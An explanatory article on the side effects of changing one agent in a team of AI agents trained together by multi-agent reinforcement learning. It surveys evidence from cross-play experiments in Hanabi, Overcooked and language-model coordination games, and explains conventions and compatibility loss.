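# Predicting the side effects of changing one AI agent in a team trained together

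## What counts as a side effect of changing one agent in a co-trained team?

A co-trained team is a set of AI agents that learned together through multi-agent reinforcement learning, by trial and error in the same environment and for a shared reward. During training, each agent adapts to the others as well as to the task, so their habits come to fit together. If developers later improve, correct or replace one agent, the others still have habits suited to the old one. A side effect is any change in the team's behaviour that the developers did not intend when they modified that agent. It may be a loss of performance or a change that performance measures do not capture, such as a check that one agent has stopped making.

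Few experiments change one member of a co-trained team and measure the effects. Much of the evidence comes from similar cases, such as agents from separate training runs, single models that have been edited, or human teams that lose a member.

### Agents, policies and the joint return

An agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns what the agent has observed so far into a choice of action. For a language model, the observation is a prompt and the action is a piece of text.

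Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter coding model to write Python programs together. One copy writes a helper function while the other writes the main function, and they exchange no messages. The system joins the two pieces and scores the result on whether both functions are present, whether the syntax is valid, how many tests the program passes, and whether the main function uses the helper properly. Both agents receive the same score.

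Neither agent sees the whole situation. The main agent has to call a function it has not read, so its code rests on a guess about what the helper will do. The formal name for such a problem is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of a set of agents, a state of the world that no agent sees in full, a set of observations and actions for each agent, a rule for how the agents' combined actions change the state, one reward for the combined actions, and a limit on the number of turns. The joint return, J, is the total reward that the team can expect:

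J(π₁, …, πₙ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

Here πᵢ is the policy of agent i, r₁ is the reward for the first turn, H is the last turn, and E is the average over randomness in the environment and in the agents' sampling. J is a function of all the policies. No agent has a return of its own, so we can judge whether an agent is better only once we specify its partners.

### Training together

Co-training adjusts the policies while the agents act as a team. Liu and colleagues had their two coders attempt each problem together several times. They compared each attempt with the average for that group of attempts, then made each agent's part in the better attempts more likely. On problems that divide naturally into two functions, the trained pair passed 71.2% of the tests, against 40.1% for the same models working side by side without training. The score for proper use of the helper rose from 24.0 to 83.7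 out of 100.

The main and helper agents arrived at several divisions of labour. Sometimes the helper function did the core work and the main function added a fallback, and other times the main agent split up the problem and left parts of it to the helper. Each division is a convention, meaning one of several ways to coordinate that work only if all the teammates follow the same one.

Other groups also train language-model teams jointly. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) introduces MAPPA, a method that starts three agents from one checkpoint and trains them at the same time with separate weights. The score of a team of 4-billion-parameter models on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 49.2% to 66.7%. MAPPA fits the definition of co-training loosely, because a separate language model scores every action by each agent and there is no single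 team reward.

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, study teams closer to the definition, in which every role receives the same reward for the final answer. They trained three kinds of team on mathematics and code, with models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and every team beat its untrained version. This improvement does not show that every team had learned to depend on its members' habits, because in two of the three designs a model trained alone and then placed in every role did as well or better. In the third design, a generator writes an answer and an evaluator accepts it or sends it back. This pair learned a joint strategy that training a single model did not produce. Zeng and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so small differences between configurations mean little.

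Researchers measure how much agents depend on their partners by comparing two scores. The self-play score is the return agents get with the partners they trained with, and the cross-play score is the return they get when paired with agents from separate training runs. A high self-play score with a low cross-play score means that the agents learned habits specific to their own partners. A modified agent returned to its old team falls between these two cases, because it trained with its teammates until it was changed. Cross-play results are therefore indirect evidence about side effects, and probably tell us more about fully replacing an agent than about lightly editing one.

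### Kinds of change

The lightest change is a prompt edit, in which a developer rewrites one agent's instructions without changing its network. *IF-MAP* (2026) describes a method for editing one agent's standing instructions inside a fixed workflow and measuring the effect on the workflow's final result. Even an edit that looks harmless can do damage. In *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026), one agent was given a new rule to answer only when it could copy the answer word for word from the evidence, and otherwise to output "not mentioned". The agent then output "not mentioned" even in runs that had the correct evidence, although the rule looks like a precaution against invented answers. That experiment changed written rules, not trained weights, so it is similar to changing an agent in a co-trained team but doesn't test that directly.

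Fine-tuning continues the training of one agent's network. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies teams whose members take turns adding to a shared text. Once one agent writes differently, the others read a different text and encounter situations that were rare in their own training. This shifts the team's occupancy, which is how often it visits each situation under its current policies, even though only one policy has changed.

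A developer may also want to remove one behaviour and keep the rest. *When Cooperation Must Change* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of web caches that have learned to divide up storage, so that one cache keeps no copy of an object because a neighbour has one and will supply it. If a new rule forbids that kind of sharing, a filter can block the forbidden requests, but the first cache may still not store the object, which slows delivery or increases traffic to the original server. The paper observes that a convention "is not owned by one agent", so blocking one agent's action leaves the rest of it in place.

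The largest change is full replacement, in which a new model takes over the role. Xie and colleagues first train the new model to behave much like the agent it replaces, then resume training the team. They prove a lower bound on the change in joint return from each later update, under conditions that include a limit on how far each policy may move. They state that this guarantee does not cover the replacement step, so the joint return may fall when the new model is swapped in.

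### Shared and separate parameters

The agents in a co-trained team are often not separable, though the phrase "changing one agent" assumes they are. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), which presents a framework for training language-model teams, distinguishes three arrangements of parameters (the numbers inside a network that training adjusts). With full sharing, all agents run on one model and differ only in their role prompts, inputs, outputs and places in the workflow. With partial sharing, each group of agents shares a model. With full separation, every agent has its own model.

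In all three arrangements, a prompt edit applies to only one role, but a change to shared weights affects every role that uses them. For example, if a developer fine-tunes a shared model to make it a stricter reviewer, the writer changes too. To change only the reviewer, the developer must first give it a separate copy of the model.

Zeng and colleagues measured how strongly one role can affect the training of the others. In one of their teams, three voters answer a question and an aggregator gives the final answer. When all four used one shared 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics, the aggregator made only a quarter of the calls but accounted for 76% to 90% of the gradient, the signal that updates the parameters. This happened because its outputs were short and the training rule gave each output equal weight regardless of length. The voters learned slowly as a result. Even in the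 version with separate policies, the three voters shared one set of trained weights, so changing one voter would have changed all three.

Sharing a policy between agents also has advantages. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compares a shared policy with dedicated ones for a team of a searcher and an answer generator. The shared policy performed slightly better early in training, perhaps because each role benefited from what the other had learned, but the dedicated policies overtook it as the roles became more specialised.

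Changing one agent can worsen what another achieves in the team, even if the two have separate weights. In Li and colleagues' data-science pipeline, one agent prepares files, a second trains a model on them, and a third uses the files and the model to make predictions. If an improved first agent saved its files under a new name, the second could not do its job, even with its weights unchanged. Li and colleagues argue that with separate weights, "improving one agent's capabilities cannot degrade another's performance". The claim holds for interference through weights, since training one network doesn't change another's, but it is wrong if "performance" means what the other agent achieves in the team.

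### A game with two levers

A small game is enough to separate the two things that happen when an agent changes. Two agents each pull a lever, A or B, without seeing the other's choice. The team scores 10 if the levers match and 0 otherwise. The old team always picks A, so J(old, old) = 10.

A developer now retrains one of the agents away from its teammate. It comes back with a better technique, worth one extra point whenever the levers match, and it has settled on B. With a partner trained for it, it earns J(new, new) = 11. With its old teammate, which still pulls A, it earns J(new, old) = 0. The effect of the change on the existing team splits into two parts:

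J(new, old) − J(old, old) = [J(new, new) − J(old, old)] − [J(new, new) − J(new, old)]

The first bracket is the gain in capability, or how much better the changed agent and partners trained for it do than the original team. The second bracket is the compatibility loss, the return lost because the changed agent works with its old teammates instead. "New, new" means the changed agent with partners trained for it, which need not be copies of it. In the game, the equation is −10 = 1 − 11, and the drop of 10 is the team's entire original return.

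The split matters because the two parts need different fixes. Suppose the retrained agent pulls A three-quarters of the time and B otherwise. Its best partner still pulls A, so J(new, new) and J(new, old) are both 8.25. The team has lost 1.75 points, but the compatibility loss is zero, so retraining the teammate would not help. In the first version, it would recover all 11 points.

The identity is algebraically trivial, since J(new, new) cancels, and it can't be used to forecast anything. J(new, new) is also harder to obtain than J(new, old), because it requires training new partners rather than just doing a test run. If that training goes badly, both brackets come out too small by the same amount.

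Results from Zeng and colleagues allow a rough calculation for a real team. They took their trained generator and evaluator and replaced the evaluator with a rule that accepts every first answer. This is direct evidence, since one member of a co-trained team changed and the other stayed as it was. They also trained a generator alone, with the same starting model and a matching prompt, to give one answer that nobody checks. That generator can stand in for a partner trained for the "always accept" rule. With accuracy on mathematics problems, in per cent, as the return, the identity gives:

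| Model size (parameters) | J(old, old) | J(new, old) | J(new, new) | Gain in capability | Compatibility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 39.5 | 9.6 | 31.4 | −8.1 | 21.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 57.6 | 38.7 | 49.9 | −7.7 | 11.2 |
| 4 billion | 75.2 | 40.0 | 66.6 | −8.6 | 26.6 |

Zeng and colleagues do not make this split themselves, and the stand-in is imperfect, but compatibility loss accounts for most of the fall at every size. The gain in capability is negative because the rule also takes away the generator's second and third tries. The compatibility loss arises because the generator had learned to finish a first answer mainly when it was likely to be right, and otherwise to run into the length limit, since the evaluator would send the unfinished attempt back. Between 56% and 90% of first attempts were unfinished, and the new rule accepted them all.

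Replacing the evaluator instead with a fixed rule that sent back every unfinished answer kept accuracy within noise of the original at the two larger sizes. The rule preserved the one evaluator behavior that the generator relied on at those sizes. At the smallest size, accuracy fell from 39.5% to 34.3% because the evaluator had also been supplying answers. In 344 of the 408 cases where a later attempt corrected a wrong first one, the evaluator had stated the right answer before the generator did.

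If the two lever-pullers had shared one network, retraining would have moved both to B and they would still have matched. Sharing a network can protect a convention in which every agent does the same thing, but not one between a generator and an evaluator, whose behaviors fit together because they differ.

### Changes that leave the reward untouched

A team can also change its behaviour while J stays the same or rises. If both lever-pullers switch from A to B, they still earn their 10 points, but anyone outside the team who relied on A is worse off. The identity covers only the return, so it leaves out such changes.

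Training itself produces such changes. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter evaluator of Zeng and colleagues rejected 464 of 692 first answers that were complete but wrong. After 90 training steps it rejected 15% of such answers, and after 220 steps it rejected one of 11. Over the same period the team's accuracy rose from 48% to about 75%. The generator had almost stopped completing wrong answers, so the evaluator's failure to reject them had very little effect on the team's accuracy. If a new generator completed wrong answers more often, the evaluator would probably let most of them through, and the old team's score would not have revealed this weakness.

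A smaller example from the same experiments is a coding team in which workers draft solutions and a synthesizer writes the final version. The workers began leaving their code blocks unclosed, which the grader counts as an error. This didn't affect the reward because the reward depended only on the synthesizer's version, and the synthesizer closed its own block. The error would appear in the final version if someone swapped in a synthesizer that copied a worker's draft unchanged.

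Work on single models suggests that a narrow test can overlook a lot. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compare a model's free-form answers before and after an intervention, then use a second model to check on fresh prompts whether each suspected difference is real. After an edit to a model's stored knowledge, they confirmed differences in about 37 of 50 groups of prompts from one collection. They point out that tests which reduce an answer to "yes" or "no" can miss such differences, because two models may give the same first word and then explain or hedge differently. Their models had no teammates, so this is only indirect evidence about teams, where the wording that such a test ignores may be the next agent's input.

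## Why do agents trained together come to depend on each other's habits?

In most team tasks, several joint strategies yield the same shared reward, and the team only has to settle on one. After that, each agent's best action depends on what the others have learned to do.

### How training breaks a tie

The two-lever game shows the process in its simplest form. Let p be the probability that the first agent pulls lever A, and q the probability that the second agent does. The team earns 10 points when the levers match, so

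J = 10[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

The rate at which J changes as p rises is 10(2q − 1). If q is exactly one half, this rate is zero and changing p does not affect J. But agents learn from a limited number of random tries, so q soon drifts. Suppose a few lucky matches on A push it to 0.52. The rate for p is now 0.4, so training raises p. Once p is above one half, the rate for q, 10(2p − 1), is also positive, and training raises q. Each increase in one agent's probability of pulling A increases the rate for the other, until both pull A almost every time. If the early lucky matches had been on B, both agents would have ended up pulling B and earned the same 10 points.

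Each of these end points is an equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing alone. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained ten agents to cross a grid to reach goals without colliding, and repeated the training 20 times from scratch. In some runs the agents learned to drive on the left, and in others on the right. When one agent joined nine from another run, it did well if the nine drove on the same side as it did and earned less otherwise.

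The number of possible conventions grows quickly with the size of the task. In another game, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go to that landmark. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and all work equally well. Speakers and listeners from separate runs could not communicate.

Training is more likely to reach some conventions than others, because some basins are much larger. Lerer and Peysakhovich also used a hunting game in which an agent earns 1 point for stepping on a plant, and both agents earn 5 if they step on a stag at the same time. Early in training the partner is rarely at the stag, so hunting earns little and both agents learn to gather plants. Ordinary joint training never found the hunting strategy. A team can therefore depend on a convention that is worse than one it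 never discovered, and an agent that switched to hunting while its partner kept gathering would earn less.

### Private meanings in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team builds a stack for each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. If a player plays a card out of order, the team loses one of its three lives. A player can use a turn to give a partner a hint that identifies all the cards of one colour or one rank in the partner's hand.

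Under the rules of Hanabi, a red hint only shows which cards are red, but joint training can give it a second meaning. Suppose one agent happens to give red hints slightly more often when its partner's first card is playable. The partner then scores slightly more often if it plays that card after a red hint, so training strengthens this response. Red hints are now a better way to get the first card played, so training strengthens the hinting habit too. Eventually a red hint means "play your first card", even if that card is blue. The five colours can be relabelled in 120 ways without changing the game, so a blue hint could have come to mean the same thing.

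Real agents develop such codes. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) cites a pair of trained agents that used a red or yellow hint to mean that the partner's newest card was playable.

Joint training does not discourage agents from adopting arbitrary conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two strangers should choose the tenth because it is the only one that stands out. If they picked at random among the other nine, they would score only 0.11 on average. Agents that train together never settle on the tenth lever, because they can agree on one of the nine and score the full point.

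Hu and colleagues then measured how far such agreements extend beyond the original partners. They trained 12 agents with a method called the Simplified Action Decoder, or SAD, using four network designs and three random seeds for each. (A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run.) They paired every agent with every other for 10,000 games per pairing and arranged the scores in a grid called a cross-play matrix. In the notation of *ConventionPlay* (2026), the entry in row i and column j is

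Xᵢⱼ = J(πᵢ, πⱼ)

The diagonal holds self-play scores and the other entries hold cross-play scores. The SAD agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one pairing, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

The size of this drop depends heavily on how the agents trained. Hu and colleagues trained another 12 agents to also predict whether each of their own cards was playable. These agents scored 24.09 in self-play, almost the same as before, but 17.65 in cross-play. A team's self-play score is therefore a poor guide to how much its members depend on each other. Differences in network design also contributed to the failures, but scores fell even without them. A previously published SAD agent scored 23.99 in self-play and 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their seed, even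 though Hu and colleagues had chosen it for its good cross-play.

### Does the same thing happen in other games?

Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024), in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, looked for the effect in a chase game with three predators and in battles from the video game StarCraft II. They trained teams with five learning algorithms and several seeds, then compared teams that had trained together with teams mixed from separate runs of the same algorithm. Overall, the teams that had trained together earned higher returns.

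Wang and colleagues also mixed agents from teams trained with different algorithms. For each pair of teams, they tried every split, from one newcomer to all but one, and averaged the results. The table shows two of the algorithms, VDN and MAPPO. The mixed score is the average over partners from the four other algorithms. The maximum return in the StarCraft tasks is 20.

| Task | VDN, own team | VDN, mixed | MAPPO, own team | MAPPO, mixed |
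|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three predators, one prey | 14.3 | 4.3 | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| 5 soldiers against 6 | 17.2 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 9.8 |
| 8 soldiers against 9 | 19.8 | 16.5 | 19.8 | 14.7 |
| 10 soldiers against 11 | 19.9 | 18.1 | 19.9 | 17.1 |

Mixing did much less harm in the largest battles, possibly because ten soldiers against eleven are less outnumbered than five against six and can make more mistakes without losing. Mixing can also help a weak team. Predators trained with a third algorithm, IQL, scored 2.0 on their own and 4.4 when mixed with VDN predators, probably because the VDN predators were more capable.

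These results probably overstate how common the dependence is. Wang and colleagues wanted teammates with distinct conventions, so they kept only tasks where the gap between matched and mismatched seeds was significant, and dropped four that failed this test, including an even battle between two groups of three soldiers. Their averages also combine all the splits, so they do not show what happens when exactly one agent changes.

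In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) replaced one agent in a team and found no loss in mean reward. They were testing whether the team would develop an "arbitrary handshake", a habit that works only if the partner gives the expected response. They used HeMAC, a simulated environment where two observers spot moving targets and two drones catch them. Each agent learned with independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), which treats the other agents as part of the environment. In each test episode, LeRoy and Kolb replaced a randomly chosen agent with one trained using a different algorithm. The mean reward was 125.06 before the swap and 129.38 after it.

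This evidence about replacing one member is fairly direct but weak. The standard deviations, 153.70 and 141.62, were larger than the means, so a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed. HeMAC also gives observers and drones different rewards, so the team only loosely fits the definition of co-training.

LeRoy and Kolb suggest that IPPO prevents handshakes because each agent's teammates keep changing during training. A later experiment makes this explanation doubtful. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents with IPPO in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. The two cooks must prepare one of three salads without talking, and each must supply one of its ingredients. The agents succeeded in 100% of episodes with their training partners and in 18.75% with unseen partners.

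A more likely explanation is that the two tasks differ. When an observer in HeMAC spots a target, nearby drones can see it automatically, so they have no private code to learn. But the cooks have to guess which salad their partner is trying to make.

Choosing different salads explains only some of the failures. Biswas and colleagues tested nine agents from separate runs and found that even agents that had settled on the same salad often failed together. They conclude that the pairs had also developed private signals unrelated to the task.

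Agents may also fail with new partners because those partners lead them into unfamiliar situations. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) traced most such failures in the original Overcooked to this cause. A partner that stands in an unusual place or puts down an onion early can lead an agent into states it rarely saw in training, where it acts badly even though it hasn't misunderstood any signal. Adding such states to the training removed much of the difficulty. Some of the failures in the three-salad game could have the same cause. A low cross-play score therefore shows that agents depend on familiar partners, but not whether they fail because their conventions don't match or because training left them unprepared for unfamiliar states.

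### Which habits depend on the partner?

Shih and colleagues distinguish rule-dependent behaviour from convention-dependent behaviour. Rule-dependent behaviour follows from the task and would arise with any competent partner. Convention-dependent behaviour is one of several equally good options that a particular group happened to choose. In their simplest example, two players each choose one of four arms and score a point if they choose the same good arm. If only one arm is good, every sensible player picks it, but if two are good, the players need a convention for which one to pick.

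An action's value here is the return the team can still earn if the partner takes that action and the other agent then responds as well as possible. If one action has a clearly higher value than the rest, the rules determine the choice. If several actions tie for the highest value, the choice depends on the partner's convention. This suggests that a developer's riskiest edits are those that affect how an agent chooses between tied actions. Improving an agent's technique for a step with only one good option is less likely to disrupt the team.

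The distinction is less clear in a real network. Shih and colleagues assume that a partner's choice in one situation is independent of its choices in others, but training changes weights that a network uses in many situations. An edit meant to change a rule-dependent step could therefore also disrupt a convention elsewhere.

In some tasks, agents have few equally good conventions to choose between, or the choice doesn't matter. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested simulated drivers from independent runs, moving from Boston to Singapore and from Singapore to Boston. Their cross-play success stayed within the normal variation of self-play. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's grid, by contrast, each group had to settle for itself which side of the road to use.

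MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, identify a class of games where agents are provably safe with new partners. They define an agent's vulnerability as the difference between its payoff with its training partners and its payoff with the worst partners it might meet. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy that has reached equilibrium has no vulnerability, because no opponent can push its payoff below the equilibrium value. They extend this to games with n players that are close to a collection of such two-player contests:

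vulnerability ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ

Here δ measures how far the real payoffs are from those of the collection, and γ is the most a player could gain by changing its strategy in any one contest. For three-player Leduc, a small version of poker, the average values were δ = 0.009 and γ = 0.004, which gives a limit of about 0.026. Consistent with this limit, agents from separate runs lost very little when they played together.

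In a tiny version of Hanabi, one player sees whether the hidden hand is A or B and sends one of two signals. Everyone earns 1 point if the two other players both name the hand correctly. Across 30 training runs, some teams learned one meaning for the signals and some learned the opposite. When players from these opposite groups played together, they could score 0 instead of 1.

The formula correctly allowed for a loss of 1, but with δ = 0.5 and γ close to zero its limit was also 1, which is the most that a payoff between 0 and 1 can fall anyway. Although a small limit guarantees safety, agents with a large limit do not necessarily depend on each other. The guarantee will also rarely cover a co-trained team, because its members gain and lose together instead of competing.

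### From separate runs to an edited agent

Almost all of this evidence comes from agents that never trained together, so it may overstate the damage from an edit that keeps most of an agent's conventions.

In the two-lever game, independent runs settle on the same lever half the time, so their average cross-play score is 5 out of 10. If instead an edit makes one agent in a team that always pulls A do so only 90% of the time, the team still earns 9 points on average. If the edited agent then continues training with its old teammate, its pulls of B earn nothing, so it learns to pull A more often again.

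Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a more general version of this result for two-player games where an agent has more reason to follow a convention the more closely its partner follows it. If learning from some starting policy leads to a convention, then learning from any policy closer to that convention also leads to it. A lightly edited agent should therefore recover its old habits if it trains with its old teammates. If a developer fine-tunes it alone, it has no incentive to return to them.

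Further training does not always repair a team, though. In another of their examples, five agents choose A or B, and each earns one point for every other agent that chooses the same letter. Suppose all five have settled on B and a developer makes one always choose A. The other four earn 3 points each by staying with B and would earn only 1 by switching alone, so they stay. The group's total falls from 20 to 12. It would return to 20 if all four switched to A together.

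People also keep their conventions when part of a task changes. Shih and colleagues had 23 pairs of volunteers practise the game with the arms, then gave them a new version. On their first try, the pairs coordinated much better in a situation where the two good arms were the same as before than in one where they had changed. This evidence is indirect because the experiment changed the task rather than the players.

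Experiments that fine-tune one agent from a shared checkpoint and return it to unchanged teammates appear to be rare. The nearest case is a planning method for Hanabi in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021). Both players start with the same trained policy, called the blueprint. During the game, one player fine-tunes its policy for 5,000 steps on simulations that look three moves ahead, and uses the new version only if it beats the blueprint by a set margin in 10,000 simulated trials. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) explains that this kind of single-agent search assumes the other players always follow the blueprint.

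*Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) notes in its survey of Hanabi agents that planning of this kind raises scores. One agent can therefore help the team by departing from a shared policy. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the player could practise with an exact copy of its partner's policy and tested each change before using it.

According to the same survey, when all the players plan in this way, a partner that expects the blueprint may misread an action that came from planning. To prevent this, every player repeats the others' calculations with the same random seed, so it knows which actions came from planning. Teammates don't have this information when one agent is changed by an ordinary edit.

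Other experiments fine-tune an agent for new partners, which is a different task from improving it for its old ones. In *CooT* (2025), large training steps (a learning rate of 10⁻⁴) sharply reduced performance, while much smaller ones (10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸) improved it slightly. Updating only the part of the network that chooses actions often worked less well than updating the whole network. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) trained agents with one group of teammates after another and found that they coordinated worse with plain fine-tuning than with a method designed for the purpose. *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning* (2021) describes a similar test in Hanabi, where an agent trains with a series of partners and periodically plays with all of them again. Researchers could adapt this test to edits by including the agent's original teammates among the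 partners.

Cross-play probably exaggerates the harm from a light edit, but some edits can do more harm than cross-play shows. Agents from independent runs sometimes agree by luck, whereas an edit that reverses the meaning of one signal will mislead the old teammates every time they rely on it. In the two-lever game, the retrained agent scores 0 with its old partner, while the cross-play average is 5. A small change can also do serious harm if mistakes have severe consequences. A Hanabi team that misreads one kind of hint may lose all three lives within a few turns, even if the edited agent plays exactly as before in every other situation.

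## Do teams of language models fail to coordinate in the same way?

Agents that learn from scratch have no common language, so their signals get their meaning from joint training. Language models already share a language such as English, so a model can tell a partner it has never worked with that the goal is in the bottom-right corner, and the partner will usually understand. This shared language could reduce the effect of changing one agent.

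But a shared language doesn't settle every choice. When two codes fit a situation equally well, two models may pick different ones, each treating its own as obvious. Most experiments on this question prompt off-the-shelf models to work together without joint training, so they are indirect evidence about teams trained together.

### Where a shared language helps

The strongest contrast with agents trained from scratch comes from Hanabi. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on the game. In one version, each model had to keep its own notes on what every player knew. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points out of 25, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Mixed teams of two to five players, with one Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini in the other seats, scored between those levels. Even when Grok 3 Mini took only one turn in five,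 its presence raised the score by about 1.7 points. By comparison, Hu and colleagues' SAD agents lost most of their points with unfamiliar partners.

Ramesh and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, and they tested only one pair of models. Their scoring is also more lenient. A team that loses all its lives keeps its points, whereas it usually scores zero in research on trained Hanabi agents, so a misread hint lowers the score less. A team that scores 11 to 15 points may also have few conventions to lose. Grok 3 Mini is the better player, which could hide a moderate loss of compatibility.

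A second study, *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), looked for private agreements between partners and found almost none. Pairs of GPT-5 agents played a game with tangrams, abstract shapes that are hard to name. One player describes a target among 20 pieces and the other has to find it. Human pairs start with long descriptions and soon agree on short labels such as "the dinosaur". Late in a session, they used about 30% as many content words per round as at the start, while the GPT-5 pairs still used about 90%. The GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 95% of rounds, but wrote about 59 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn, against about 7 for people.

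The agents also used much the same words as their partners, but this overlap came from the model and the task, not from their history together. Wang and colleagues tested this by building artificial pairs, combining rounds from two different conversations about the same shape. In real GPT-5 pairs, 97.9% of turns contained wording that both players used, compared with 98.2% in the artificial pairs. Among people, real partners shared far more wording than artificial ones.

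This suggests that replacing one of these agents with a fresh copy would do little harm, since the pair had no private labels to lose. However, the artificial pairs were transcripts, and no agent played with a new partner. Both players were also the same model, so the result doesn't show what a different model would do.

Models can sometimes coordinate without exchanging messages. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models questions with several possible answers, taken from experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured how likely two randomly chosen players were to give the same answer. When told simply to pick an answer, the models agreed more often than people did. When told to match a partner, they remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham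 ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture.

Models from the same family agreed more often, which suggests that replacing a model with another from its family is safer than bringing in one from a different developer. More reasoning did not help models agree. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long explanation and then chose the first option in a list that the experimenters had shuffled. Two copies that follow this rule will disagree whenever their lists start with different options.

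### The Cat and Dog game

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, studied what happens when the choice of code is arbitrary. Their main example is a game for two players, Alice and Bob, with a wall between them. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, chosen at random, and Bob has to work out which it is. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side, leave it off, remove the wall, or end the game. If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal or decline to guess. Both players receive the same rewards:

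| Player | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Turn the light on or leave it off | 0 |
| Alice | Remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal | −5 |
| Alice | End the game | 1 |
| Bob | Guess correctly | 10 |
| Bob | Guess wrongly | −10 |
| Bob | Decline to guess | 0.5 |

There are two perfect codes. The light can mean "cat" when it is on and "dog" when it is off, or the reverse. Either earns 10 points if both players use it. Removing the wall needs no code and earns −5 + 10 = 5 points.

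Suppose Bob always guesses, and p is the probability that he uses the same code as Alice. Signalling with the light then earns, on average,

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Signalling earns more than the 5 from removing the wall only if p is above 0.75. Two strangers have no reason to prefer either code, so p is one half, signalling earns 0, and Alice should remove the wall. In a pair trained together, p is close to 1, and Alice should use the light. If a developer then edits Bob so that p falls below 0.75, removing the wall is better, but Alice will keep signalling unless she also learns to change.

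### Two "natural" conventions

The prompts in these experiments told each agent that it would play with independently developed partners and should choose actions that would work with them, but pairs of different models still scored well below the safe 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for the cat, so it coordinated with copies of itself but not with other models.

In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither code was inherently better and that removing the wall would guarantee 5 points. But it still matched "light on" with "cat", because an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 wrote that the opposite code was "the natural convention", because a light is an active warning and so means "dog". Its reasoning did not include the option of declining to guess.

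This differs from the failures of agents trained from scratch, whose codes had worked with their old partners. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had no old partner in this game. Each made up a code during the game and acted as if the other player already knew it.

Some models had no consistent code. Hayler and colleagues prompted each model 100 times from the same position. When playing Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on no matter which animal they saw. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 points when paired with a copy of itself. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall when playing Alice and avoided guessing from the light when playing Bob, which is the best strategy with a stranger.

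The same problem appeared in a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. Most failures came from conventions that only one player was following. For example, some players took every hint to mean that the hinted cards would be worth playing, when their partner hadn't meant that. These failures don't fit easily with the smooth results of Ramesh and colleagues, although the smaller game gives the team only one life, so a misread hint does more harm.

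### How small edits change the choice

As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of trials. When Hayler and colleagues added a short statement to the prompt that its partner was an identical instance of the same model, the rate fell to about 5%. GPT-5.2 now turned the light on almost every time, whichever animal it saw. A light that is always on gives Bob no information, so if he guesses, the team earns 0 on average instead of 5.

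The statement could have helped a model with a stable view of which code was natural, because its copy would share that view and the pair could earn 10 points. GPT-5.2 acted as if it had such a view, but its choices did not follow a stable code. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think also became less cautious, removing the wall about 50% of the time when they saw a dog, down from over 95%.

The weights, rules and rewards all stayed the same. A developer could easily add such a statement as helpful background without thinking of it as a change to the agent's behaviour. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) found a milder effect in a game where players decide how much to pay into a common fund. Telling models that they were playing against themselves changed their contributions by at most 4 points, in five or six of nine combinations of prompts. The comparison is looser because players in that game have partly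 conflicting interests.

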